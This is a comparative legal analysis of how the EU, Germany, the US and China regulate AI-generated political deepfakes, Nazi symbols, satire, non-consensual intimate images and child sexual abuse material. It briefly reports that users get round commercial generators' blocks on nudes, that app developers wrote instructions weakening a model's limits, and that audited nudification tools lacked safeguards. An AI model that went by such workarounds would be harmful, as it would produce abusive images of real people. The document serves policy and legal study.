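Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general list of forbidden political content like the one in Article 4 of China's Interim Measures, so a company can't judge a political picture by its subject alone. It also has to consider whether viewers would believe the picture, where the user will publish it and sometimes its purpose. A user might request a cartoon mocking a head of government, a photorealistic picture of police arresting a candidate a week before a vote (when no arrest took place), or a Berlin street in 1936 with swastika flags.

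### Symbols, insults and false facts in national law

Section 86a of the German Criminal Code punishes distributing or publicly using the symbols of Nazi and banned organisations with a fine or up to three years in prison. The ban covers the swastika, SS runes, the Hitler salute and anything similar enough to be mistaken for them. It also covers producing such material for distribution, so someone who designs a swastika banner for a rally may commit an offence before showing it to anybody. Generating an image of these symbols for private study is not an offence.

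The code makes an exception for art, science, teaching, civic education, reporting on current or historical events, and similar purposes. The Berlin street can therefore lawfully appear in a school history book or on the cover of a novel. Companies can be cautious about relying on the exception. For years video game publishers removed swastikas from the German editions of games about the Second World War, until the industry's rating body agreed in 2018 to judge each game separately.

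Political criticism is harder to classify. In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a crossed-out swastika is lawful because it plainly opposes Nazism. In 2024 Berlin's highest regional court ruled against an American writer whom a lower court had acquitted. He had posted his book cover, which showed a swastika through a medical mask, to attack pandemic policy. The cover compared that policy to Nazism, so its rejection of Nazism was less obvious than that of a crossed-out swastika.

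Holocaust denial is a separate crime under section 130, punishable by up to five years in prison. A fake photograph of cheerful, well-fed prisoners at Auschwitz could fall under it if someone posts the picture as proof that nobody died there. A 2008 EU decision requires every member state to punish public denial or gross trivialisation of the Holocaust, at least where it is likely to incite violence or hatred. No such decision exists for symbols. France bans the public display of Nazi uniforms and emblems, except in films, shows and exhibitions about history, and several other member states have no general ban.

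A cartoon that shows a chancellor with an enormous nose on a sinking ship is lawful throughout the EU. German courts separate a cartoon's message from its exaggeration and ask whether either one attacks the person's dignity. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that cartoons of Bavaria's premier, Franz Josef Strauß, as a copulating pig attacked his dignity. The European Court of Human Rights was more lenient in 2007, when it ruled that Austria had violated free expression by banning a painting of politicians in sexual scenes.

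Germany also has an insult law, and section 188 raises the penalties when an insult could seriously hinder a politician's public work. In 2024 police searched the home of a Bavarian man who had reposted a mock shampoo advertisement that called the economics minister an idiot. Prosecutors would probably not win many cases about cartoons, but a police search is already a severe consequence for a joke.

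A fake image of a candidate's arrest is a factual claim. In Germany, publishing it is criminal defamation if the publisher knows that no arrest took place, and the candidate can also ask a court for an interim injunction. France has a faster procedure for elections. In the three months before a national vote, a judge can order a platform to stop the spread of false information and must decide within 48 hours. The falsehood and the risk to the vote must both be obvious, and the spread must be deliberate, massive and artificial or automated, so a fake that spreads only because ordinary users share it would not qualify.

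### What the EU adds

EU law regulates how platforms and advertisers spread political pictures. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that very large platforms set up election teams, work with fact-checkers and label deepfakes to meet their duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks to elections. Platforms that offer a generator should also test it for election risks and consider filtering requests. The guidelines aren't binding, but a platform that departs from them may have to show the Commission that its own measures work equally well. The guidelines don't apply to a small independent generator, and they don't make the fake arrest picture illegal where national law allows it.

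The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from parties and candidates, as well as other messages, usually paid, that are designed to influence a vote. Each advertisement must carry a label, name its sponsor and the election it concerns, and link to a notice about its cost and targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people have agreed to it.

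The regulation does not require an advertisement to be true. A party that paid to spread the fake arrest under a correct label would comply with the regulation but could still commit defamation. The regulation also does not cover unpaid personal opinions. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in 2025 and blamed the regulation, so a fake there is now more likely to spread as an ordinary post.

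### State laws on election deepfakes

American law protects both the cartoon and the image of the Berlin street. In 1978 the Illinois Supreme Court held that even swastikas displayed by neo-Nazis were protected speech, in a case about a march through Skokie, a town where many Holocaust survivors lived.

A candidate could sue over the picture of the fake arrest, but a public figure must prove that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is easy to prove against the person who had the picture made and much harder against those who shared it. A judgment would also come long after the vote, so many states have passed laws specifically on election deepfakes.

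Twenty-nine states had laws on political deepfakes in effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes only for a set period before an election, while Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosure, though MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon among the states that ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Most time limits cover the 90 days before an election and Texas's covers 30, so a picture published a week before the vote falls within all of them.

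Whether these laws cover still pictures depends on their wording. Texas's law, as passed in 2019, defines a deepfake as a video. Minnesota's includes photographs and electronic images but refers to a person's "speech or conduct", which might not describe a fake picture of police arresting a candidate. A court would probably still apply the law to such a picture. These laws mostly concern the people who distribute a picture, so a company that only generates one for a single user is less exposed to liability than a company whose generator posts directly to a public feed.

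### Kohls v. Bonta

The leading case began with a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published it on 26 July 2024 and labelled it as parody. In it, an AI copy of Harris's voice calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". After Elon Musk shared the video, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes after the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's company X Corp. later filed their own suits, which the court joined to his.

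The first bill, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute election content. It prohibited "materially deceptive" pictures, video and audio that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election result. Anyone who received such content could sue. The bill allowed satire only with a prominent disclaimer.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*). He issued his final decision on 29 August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Mendez agreed that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters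 to stay at home.

But the law failed strict scrutiny because California could have used means that restricted speech less. It punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one, which discriminates by viewpoint. It also went further than defamation or fraud law because it didn't require proof of actual harm. Mendez listed narrower options, such as covering only lies about when, where and how to vote, or letting only the injured candidate sue.

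Mendez ruled against the law despite the disclaimer, which would have filled the whole screen in many of the plaintiffs' videos and, he wrote, would "kill the joke". He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it harms her prospects. The state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law.

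The second bill, AB 2655, required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label what the law covered. According to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), users upload about 12,000 hours of video to Rumble every day, and to comply, its reviewers would need to know what at least 866 candidates had really said.

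Mendez decided this part of the case under Section 230, because removing and labelling users' posts is the kind of publisher's work that the statute protects. He therefore did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. His ruling concerned what users upload, so it doesn't settle whether Section 230 protects a company whose own generator made the picture. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars California from enforcing the law against X and Rumble. In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce it against any other platform unless an appeal court sets the judgment aside.

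California appealed the AB 2655 injunction, but not the one on AB 2839, to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025, and both sides filed their main briefs early in 2026. Kohls's lawyers listed no ruling as of August 2026, and both injunctions stand unless the Ninth Circuit has since changed or lifted the one on AB 2655. The injunction on AB 2839 names only the three plaintiffs, so in theory California could enforce that law against someone else, though that person would have a strong precedent to cite. A third California law, AB 2355, was not part of the case. It requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, as WashU Law's *Political Media* explains.

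### Minnesota, Hawaii and Montana

Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and intends to harm a candidate or influence the result. X Corp. sued in 2025, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (internetcases, 2025) reports that the judge first put the constitutional claims on hold because Kohls had brought a similar case. In December 2025 she rejected the Section 230 claim because, according to FindLaw, X lacked standing to bring it, having not shown that the law had injured it or was likely to.

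Kohls's own Minnesota case also failed on preliminary questions. The courts held that he had no standing because his videos carry a parody label and the law covers only realistic fakes. His fellow plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. The Eighth Circuit decided on 9 February 2026 that this was too long for an emergency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In March, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* listed no answer by August. No later ruling is on record in either case, so Minnesota's ban remains in force and its constitutionality is undecided.

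On 30 January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on the merits. The law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes. It allowed such media with a disclaimer, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Hawaii has since passed a different law, which bans deepfakes in advertisements without the consent of the person shown.

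The Montana case is the closest to what image generators ordinarily do because it concerns still pictures. A political committee altered photographs of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge found the state's disclosure law too broad but blocked it only for the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

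Disclosure laws can therefore fail in court even though they are milder than bans, as Hawaii's and Montana's did. Minnesota's much harsher law remains in force because no court has ruled on the main question. The laws still in force have survived mostly because few people have challenged them.

### Deciding on the three requests

The legal answers differ most for the fake arrest, and so does the amount that a company can learn from the request.

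| Request | Germany | United States | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a head of government | Lawful unless it attacks the person's dignity | Protected | Very little |
| Fake arrest a week before a vote | Defamation if someone knowingly publishes it as fact | Possible defamation; a few states ban distribution and others require disclosure | Whether the user will publish it, label it or use it in a lesson about fakes |
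| Berlin street in 1936 | Lawful for art, history and teaching | Protected | Whether the user wants history or propaganda |

A generator can make the cartoon in both places. In the Berlin street scene, period clothes, old cars and a street full of flags suggest a historical purpose, while a clean swastika on a blank background suggests that the user wants a banner or a sticker. A company serving Germany can reasonably make the street scene and refuse the isolated swastika, though it will sometimes refuse a museum with a legitimate use for the symbol.

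Few uses of a fake arrest image require a realistic picture of a real candidate, and cropping can remove a label. A company has good grounds to refuse to make such a picture everywhere.

### Replying in the last days before a vote

Whether an American state may ban the fake arrest depends largely on counter-speech, the idea that the remedy for a false statement is a true one. Mendez relied heavily on this idea. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supports these laws, makes the usual objection in its *Tracker* that a fake released days or hours before an election leaves no time to debunk it. California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that user-written notes on X and X's chatbot, Grok, already correct false posts on a large scale.

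That evidence shows that corrections can reach many posts, but their timing limits their effect. A 2025 study of X's Community Notes by Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues found that further reposts fell by about 46 per cent once a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had happened before the note arrived. The 12 per cent figure is more relevant to a fake released on the morning of a vote.

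In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it at once, the press reported her denial, and she won with about 63 per cent of the vote, but she was already well known and far ahead in the polls. A candidate for a town council, or one targeted by a fake that circulates in private chats, may never get a denial to the voters who saw it.

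French law addresses the problem without mentioning AI. Candidates may not raise a new point of controversy so late that their opponents cannot usefully respond, and nobody may publish election propaganda from the day before the vote. This ban also limits a victim's reply.

The objection that corrections may arrive too late in the last days before an election is a good argument for a narrow law, such as one limited to the final week and to realistic fakes of specific events, but a weak defence of AB 2839, which applied for 120 days before an election and covered jokes. Even a narrow law would face strict scrutiny, and the state would have to provide evidence that corrections arrive too late, which California did not.

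### Effects on votes and beliefs

AI-made pictures are common in American politics. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined images shared on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, and their detector classified about 12 per cent as AI-generated. Roughly a tenth of the users who shared such images did 80 per cent of the sharing. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* gives examples from the 2026 midterms, including a Los Angeles candidate as Batman and three members of Congress falsely shown as a "throuple". Many of these pictures are closer to cartoons than to the fake arrest.

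People believe realistic fakes about as often as they believe other false stories. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed invented political scandals to a representative sample of 5,750 Americans as deepfake videos, audio recordings or written headlines. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed it, and the other formats were just as convincing. Lucas later testified as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in California, where he called the concern about deepfakes speculative. The study supports a narrower point, that a law aimed only at AI doesn't cover other equally convincing falsehoods.

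A correction may also undo only part of the damage. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Many viewers who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt. This is the best available evidence against relying on counter-speech for the fake arrest, although the people in the videos weren't real candidates and nobody was voting.

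Deepfakes could also help politicians deny real scandals. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true story as misinformation gained support when the story was in writing, but not when it was on video.

None of these studies measured votes. California's expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. In Minnesota, the judge excluded a declaration by the state's expert on deepfakes, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, because it cited nonexistent papers generated by an AI model. An effect is most plausible when a believable fake appears on the last day of a close local race, but researchers are least likely to be collecting data there.

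## Sexual images: what each regime forbids and which safeguards it expects

China, the European Union and the United States disagree less about sexual images than about political ones. All three can punish people who spread sexual fakes of real people, and all prosecute the distribution of sexual images of children. They differ on adult pornography, which China bans, and on who must prevent sexual fakes. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI tools that lack adequate safeguards against them, while American federal law mostly applies to the person who publishes an image and the platform that hosts it.

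These images fall into three legal categories. Lawful adult material shows consenting adults, or adults who don't exist. A non-consensual intimate image is a real or AI-made picture that shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material shows someone under 18 in sexual conduct, and some legal definitions include realistic images of children who don't exist. A classifier can't detect consent or verify the age of an AI-made person, who has no actual age.

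### Adult pornography

Chinese criminal law has no exception for consenting adults. Article 363 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who produces, sells or distributes obscene material for profit, with up to life imprisonment in the worst cases. Sharing it without profit can bring up to two years in prison. Explicit depictions of sexual acts count as obscene, but medical works and works of real artistic merit with erotic content do not. Under judicial interpretations from 2004 and 2010, 200 obscene pictures are enough for a for-profit prosecution, or 100 if they show children under 14, and a busy image service could pass both thresholds within minutes.

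Prosecutors already apply this law to AI. In 2024 Chinese state media reported the case of a technician who had used open-source software to make nearly 7,000 fake nudes, which he sold for about 1.5 yuan each. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, an AI companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for eighteen months. The app produced text in reply to users' messages, but the court held the developers responsible, partly because they had written instructions that weakened the model's own limits. They appealed, and no final ruling is on record. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose image generator produces pornography on request.

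EU law doesn't ban pornography, and member states mostly restrict children's access to it. German law, for example, requires pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults.

American law protects most pornography as speech, but not obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Community standards vary, so a national service can't be sure what a jury in a conservative district would decide, although prosecutions over ordinary adult material are rare. Many states require pornographic sites to check visitors' ages. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law, which applies when more than a third of a site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. An image generator sold for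 making pornography would meet that threshold, though a general one rarely would.

### Two ways a tool can break the EU ban

EU law previously dealt with sexual deepfakes indirectly, as violations of privacy and transparency rules (Euronews, 2026). The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of such a person in sexually explicit activity, without consent. Point (bb) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

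Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the AI generation itself, so someone who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not thereby agreed to an AI-generated version.

Article 5(1a) narrows these two points, which would otherwise ban almost every capable image generator. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, as with a nudification site (one that uses AI to undress real people in photographs). The same ban applies to a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and produces such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. The safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct any misuse that the provider observes or others report. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement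 Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Luxembourg regulator as saying that the measure "is not a strict prohibition."

A separate rule applies to deployers, who break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency therefore does not break the ban if a poorly filtered image editor produces a nude by accident. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. That is probably too broad, because a private user is not a deployer. A teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photograph is more likely to fall under national criminal law.

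### Safeguards and exclusions

Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, lists measures that a provider could take: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, designing safe prompts and output controls, checking requests while the service runs, classifying and filtering content, restricting use, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. A provider doesn't have to take all of them. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers should also plan for users who try to get round the measures.

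A tool built to make intimate images of real people may still be lawful if those people consent. Under the recital, such a tool should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person pictured. A tick box for the user would not achieve this, because the user is usually someone else.

The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people who are not identifiable, or partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. Clothes try-on apps and medical simulations are also lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person consents, and doctors may use such images to treat someone who is unable to consent. Intimate parts include exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so whether the ban covers a generated image of a stranger in a bikini may depend on how much the bikini reveals. An image with an absurd setting can still be banned, because the realism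 test concerns the person's face, voice or body.

Article 5(1b) also excludes edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity, such as adjusting the brightness or replacing the background. A defence lawyer could argue that this exclusion covers face swaps, because putting a colleague's face on a pornographic photograph exposes no more of the body in it. The better reading is that the swap creates a new intimate image of the colleague, who was not in the original. Under that reading, many apps could fall under the prohibition. BeSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 could make deepfake nudes.

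### A photo editor and a downloadable model

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor in the EU that is not intended for undressing people. If testers can repeatedly get a nude of a real person with ordinary requests, the company must show that its safeguards are reasonable and adequate. A filter on requests is a weak defence by itself, because a user can avoid the word "naked" or upload a nude and ask for a face swap. The company would also need to check uploaded pictures and results, give people a way to report problems, and block the methods they report.

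OpenAI and Google block requests for nudes of real people, but users can get round these blocks (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). One successful workaround does not automatically make either company's product illegal, but failing to fix it after researchers have reported it would be much harder to defend.

Article 5 is harder to apply to an open-weight model. Its ban covers AI systems, and a file of weights alone is a model, so the ban more clearly applies to whoever adds an interface and offers the result to the public. As Koever explains, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified system. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), two staff members of the human rights group AlgorithmWatch, had asked for this rule in April. In *Addition to the AI Act*, they argued that no developer can guarantee that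 its safeguards will withstand every attempt to bypass them.

A developer who releases a complete open-source system has fewer ways to correct misuse, because it can't recall the copies. Recital 12 allows for this by judging corrective measures in light of how the developer distributed the system. Data cleaning and refusal training matter most because their effects remain in downloaded copies. It is unclear how much work counts as "significant technical modification". Retraining a model for weeks surely does, but spending a few minutes loading a small add-on file that someone else made may not.

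AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models where users can also run hosted tools, called Spaces, without downloading anything. According to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026), seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on the platform made a woman topless after a plain six-word request. AI Forensics also set up its own Space, which recorded requests without producing images. It logged more than a thousand requests in a week, 73 per cent of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 per cent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Some visitors may have tried again when they received no picture, so there may have been fewer people than requests.

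Of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics audited, 3 per cent showed evidence of moderation. Defenders of open-source software argue that Hugging Face neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that holding it responsible would mean holding any cloud company responsible for what its customers do. This defence is reasonable when the platform only stores a model file. It is weaker for a Space, because the platform's own computers may be generating the nude image and its rules already forbid it.

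### Fines and the first days of the ban

As with the AI Act's other prohibited practices, the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A small nudification company with a turnover of 3 million euros could therefore be fined at most 210,000 euros, which may not deter it. An order to leave the EU market would cost the company more, if authorities can enforce it.

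The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) announced draft guidelines on the bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027, and says that people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. On the first day of the bans, the Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how these apps reach users through their services.

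Enforcement of the AI Act varies by country. Koever reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties. In June, according to Soares, only eight member states had designated an authority, and some of those lacked the national legislation they needed to act. Austria had still not designated an authority on the day the ban began, according to a statement its Green party issued that day (Grüne, 2026).

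That same morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. To avoid using a real person's image, the testers uploaded an AI-generated photograph to ten sites. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the figure in it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sites sent the photograph to a model labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

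This test can't prove that the sites broke the law, because the woman in the photograph did not exist and so could not refuse consent, but it shows that they had no working barrier against the most obvious kind of upload. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process uploads or a legal way to test them with pictures that real people donate. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) says that the tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the operators had known the date since July.

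### An audit of the European Parliament

The older rules did little to protect politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google's search tools to look for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They searched between 26 and 30 September and did not download any pictures. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted or linked with such material. Forty-six were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

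The phrase "depicted or linked" covers different situations. The search found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. For 22 members it found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside the person's biography or portrait. Many of the other results were old search entries, and some may never have led to a picture. The one-in-six figure therefore measures exposure to this trade more than the number of women with a fake image online. The search could also miss images in private chats and on sites that Google doesn't index.

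Shultz and colleagues blame three features of the EU's rules: they apply after the harm is done, they depend on victims to find and report it, and the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Authorities seized the well-known site CFAKE in June, but nearly four months later its entries still appeared in searches for ten members. The ban addresses the first problem by targeting the tools but does nothing about pictures that already exist.

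### Crimes of sharing in the EU

Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, covers the people who spread these images. By 14 June 2027, member states must make it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, or to make and then publish a fake that shows the person in sexual activity, if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. Threatening to publish such material must also be a crime.

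The directive leaves gaps that the AI Act covers only in part. The directive doesn't require states to punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. Its wording on fakes mentions sexually explicit activities but not intimate parts, so a plain nude might fall outside it. States may go further, so a company can't assume that the same picture is a crime in every member state.

### The United States: publishing, removal and lawsuits

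The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real pictures and "digital forgeries". When the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the Act exempts pictures on matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The first known conviction under the Act came in April 2026, when an Ohio man who had made AI images of women he knew pleaded guilty.

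The American offence covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. The EU ban seems to require less realism, only a credible depiction of the person's face, voice or body. An AI nude too glossy to be mistaken for a photograph might therefore be banned in the EU without being an offence in the United States.

Platforms have had to remove such images since 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, says a platform must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation can cost $53,088, so ignoring 100 requests could cost about $5.3 million.

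This duty applies to a "covered platform", which means a public service that primarily provides a forum for user content, or one that regularly publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images. A generator that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it is probably not such a forum. A generator with a public gallery comes closer, and one built into a social network is part of a service the Act clearly covers. A nudification site might qualify under the second part of the definition. No court has settled these questions. The removal duty also does not require a generator to prevent the picture from being made, which is the largest difference from the EU.

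The DEFIANCE Act would let the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue those who made or shared it for up to $150,000, or up to $250,000 if the deepfake is linked to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. The Senate passed the bill in January 2026, but no House vote is on record.

Some states target the tools directly. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 621, lets victims and public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service to operate, such as a payment or hosting provider that continues to serve it after a warning. A Minnesota bill forbids websites and apps to offer nudification at all, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. San Francisco's city attorney sued a group of nudification sites in 2024 under general consumer protection law.

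### Sexual images of children

The EU's ban on tools that make child sexual abuse material applies in the same two ways as the ban on intimate images. It uses the definition in a 2011 directive, which includes realistic images of children who don't exist. Recital 13 permits testing for compliance, so a company may check its own safeguards without breaking the ban.

The 2011 directive still has a gap, because it lets member states choose not to punish someone who makes realistic images of fictional children purely for private use, provided that no real abuse material was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. In February 2024 the Commission proposed a new directive that would deal with AI-made material more explicitly. The Council agreed on its position in December 2024 and the European Parliament in June 2025, but no final text is on record, and the 2026 regulation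 still relies on the 2011 directive.

American law has a similar gap for constitutional reasons. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appear to show a minor, because producing them harms no real child. The decision left in place the ban on altering pictures of identifiable children, so a nudified photograph of a real pupil remains illegal. In 2003 Congress responded with a law against obscene images of child abuse, including drawings. The Eighth Circuit applied it to anime pictures in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the child is real or fictional. Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that case.

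In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a Wisconsin man faces charges of using the open-weight model Stable Diffusion to make hyper-realistic images of children, of possessing and distributing them, and of sending some to a minor. On 25 August the judges unanimously upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects possession of obscene material at home. A later decision excluded images of real children from that protection, but PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* explains that these pictures showed no particular child.

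The other charges were not part of the appeal and remain. *7th Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that one judge agreed with the result but asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. Calvert (2026) made the same request in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*. There is no record of the Supreme Court agreeing to take the case. The ruling does little to protect a company that runs a generator, because the company produces the picture and sends it to someone, and its servers are not a home.

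China applies its general obscenity law to such material, with lower thresholds when the images show children under 14. Whether the child exists matters much less there, because the law forbids the picture either way.

### Over-removal and vagueness

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the TAKE IT DOWN Act will cause platforms to delete lawful pictures. Platforms can be fined for wrongly keeping an image but face no liability for deleting a lawful one in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest its removal. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

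Supporters reply that the Act covers only intimate images, that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and that a fake nude can reach a whole school within 48 hours. That speed justifies fast removal, but not the Act's lack of an appeal afterwards. An appeal would do little harm to genuine victims if the picture stayed down during the review.

The objection that the rules are vague applies mainly to the EU. Its "reasonable and adequate" standard sets no numerical target, whereas China's standard requires a generator to refuse 95 per cent of forbidden test requests. A European company whose filters stop 98 per cent of attempts can't tell whether it has complied. With a million attempts, the remaining 2 per cent would produce 20,000 pictures.

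The usual reply is that a fixed percentage or list of measures would soon be out of date, and would protect companies that met it even while their users shared new ways around the safeguards. Referring to the state of the art also lets regulators compare a company with its competitors. These arguments are persuasive for large providers, which can document their tests and track their competitors. Small developers have a better case for asking the Commission to include worked examples in the final guidelines.

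Critics quoted by Soares want the ban to be broader. The researcher Silvia Semenzin points to AI images that remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which can violate her privacy without showing any of the listed body parts. The list misses such cases, but engineers can test for the parts it names. Semenzin also wants the person who makes or shares an image to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove they didn't give it.

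The EU ban may also cause over-refusal. It permits medical images and non-realistic nude art, but it doesn't require any generator to make them. A company that risks 7 per cent of its turnover for making a banned image, and nothing for refusing a lawful one, will probably refuse some lawful requests, including the breast cancer leaflet.

| Regime | Adult material | Non-consensual intimate images | Child sexual abuse material | Expected safeguards |
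|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Banned if obscene, even with consent | Banned if obscene; the person shown can also sue | Covered by obscenity law, with lower thresholds | Review of requests and results; tests before launch |
| European Union | Lawful; national rules on children's access | Tools banned if built for this or without adequate safeguards; states must punish harmful sharing by June 2027 | Tools banned on the same two grounds; includes realistic fictional children | "Reasonable and adequate" measures, and correction of misuse |
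| United States | Protected unless obscene; age checks in many states | Publishing is a crime; platforms must remove within 48 hours | Images of real children banned; fictional ones if obscene, except for possession at home in the Seventh Circuit | No general federal duty to prevent; some state laws on tools |

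## Pictures of real people: consent, parody and the dead

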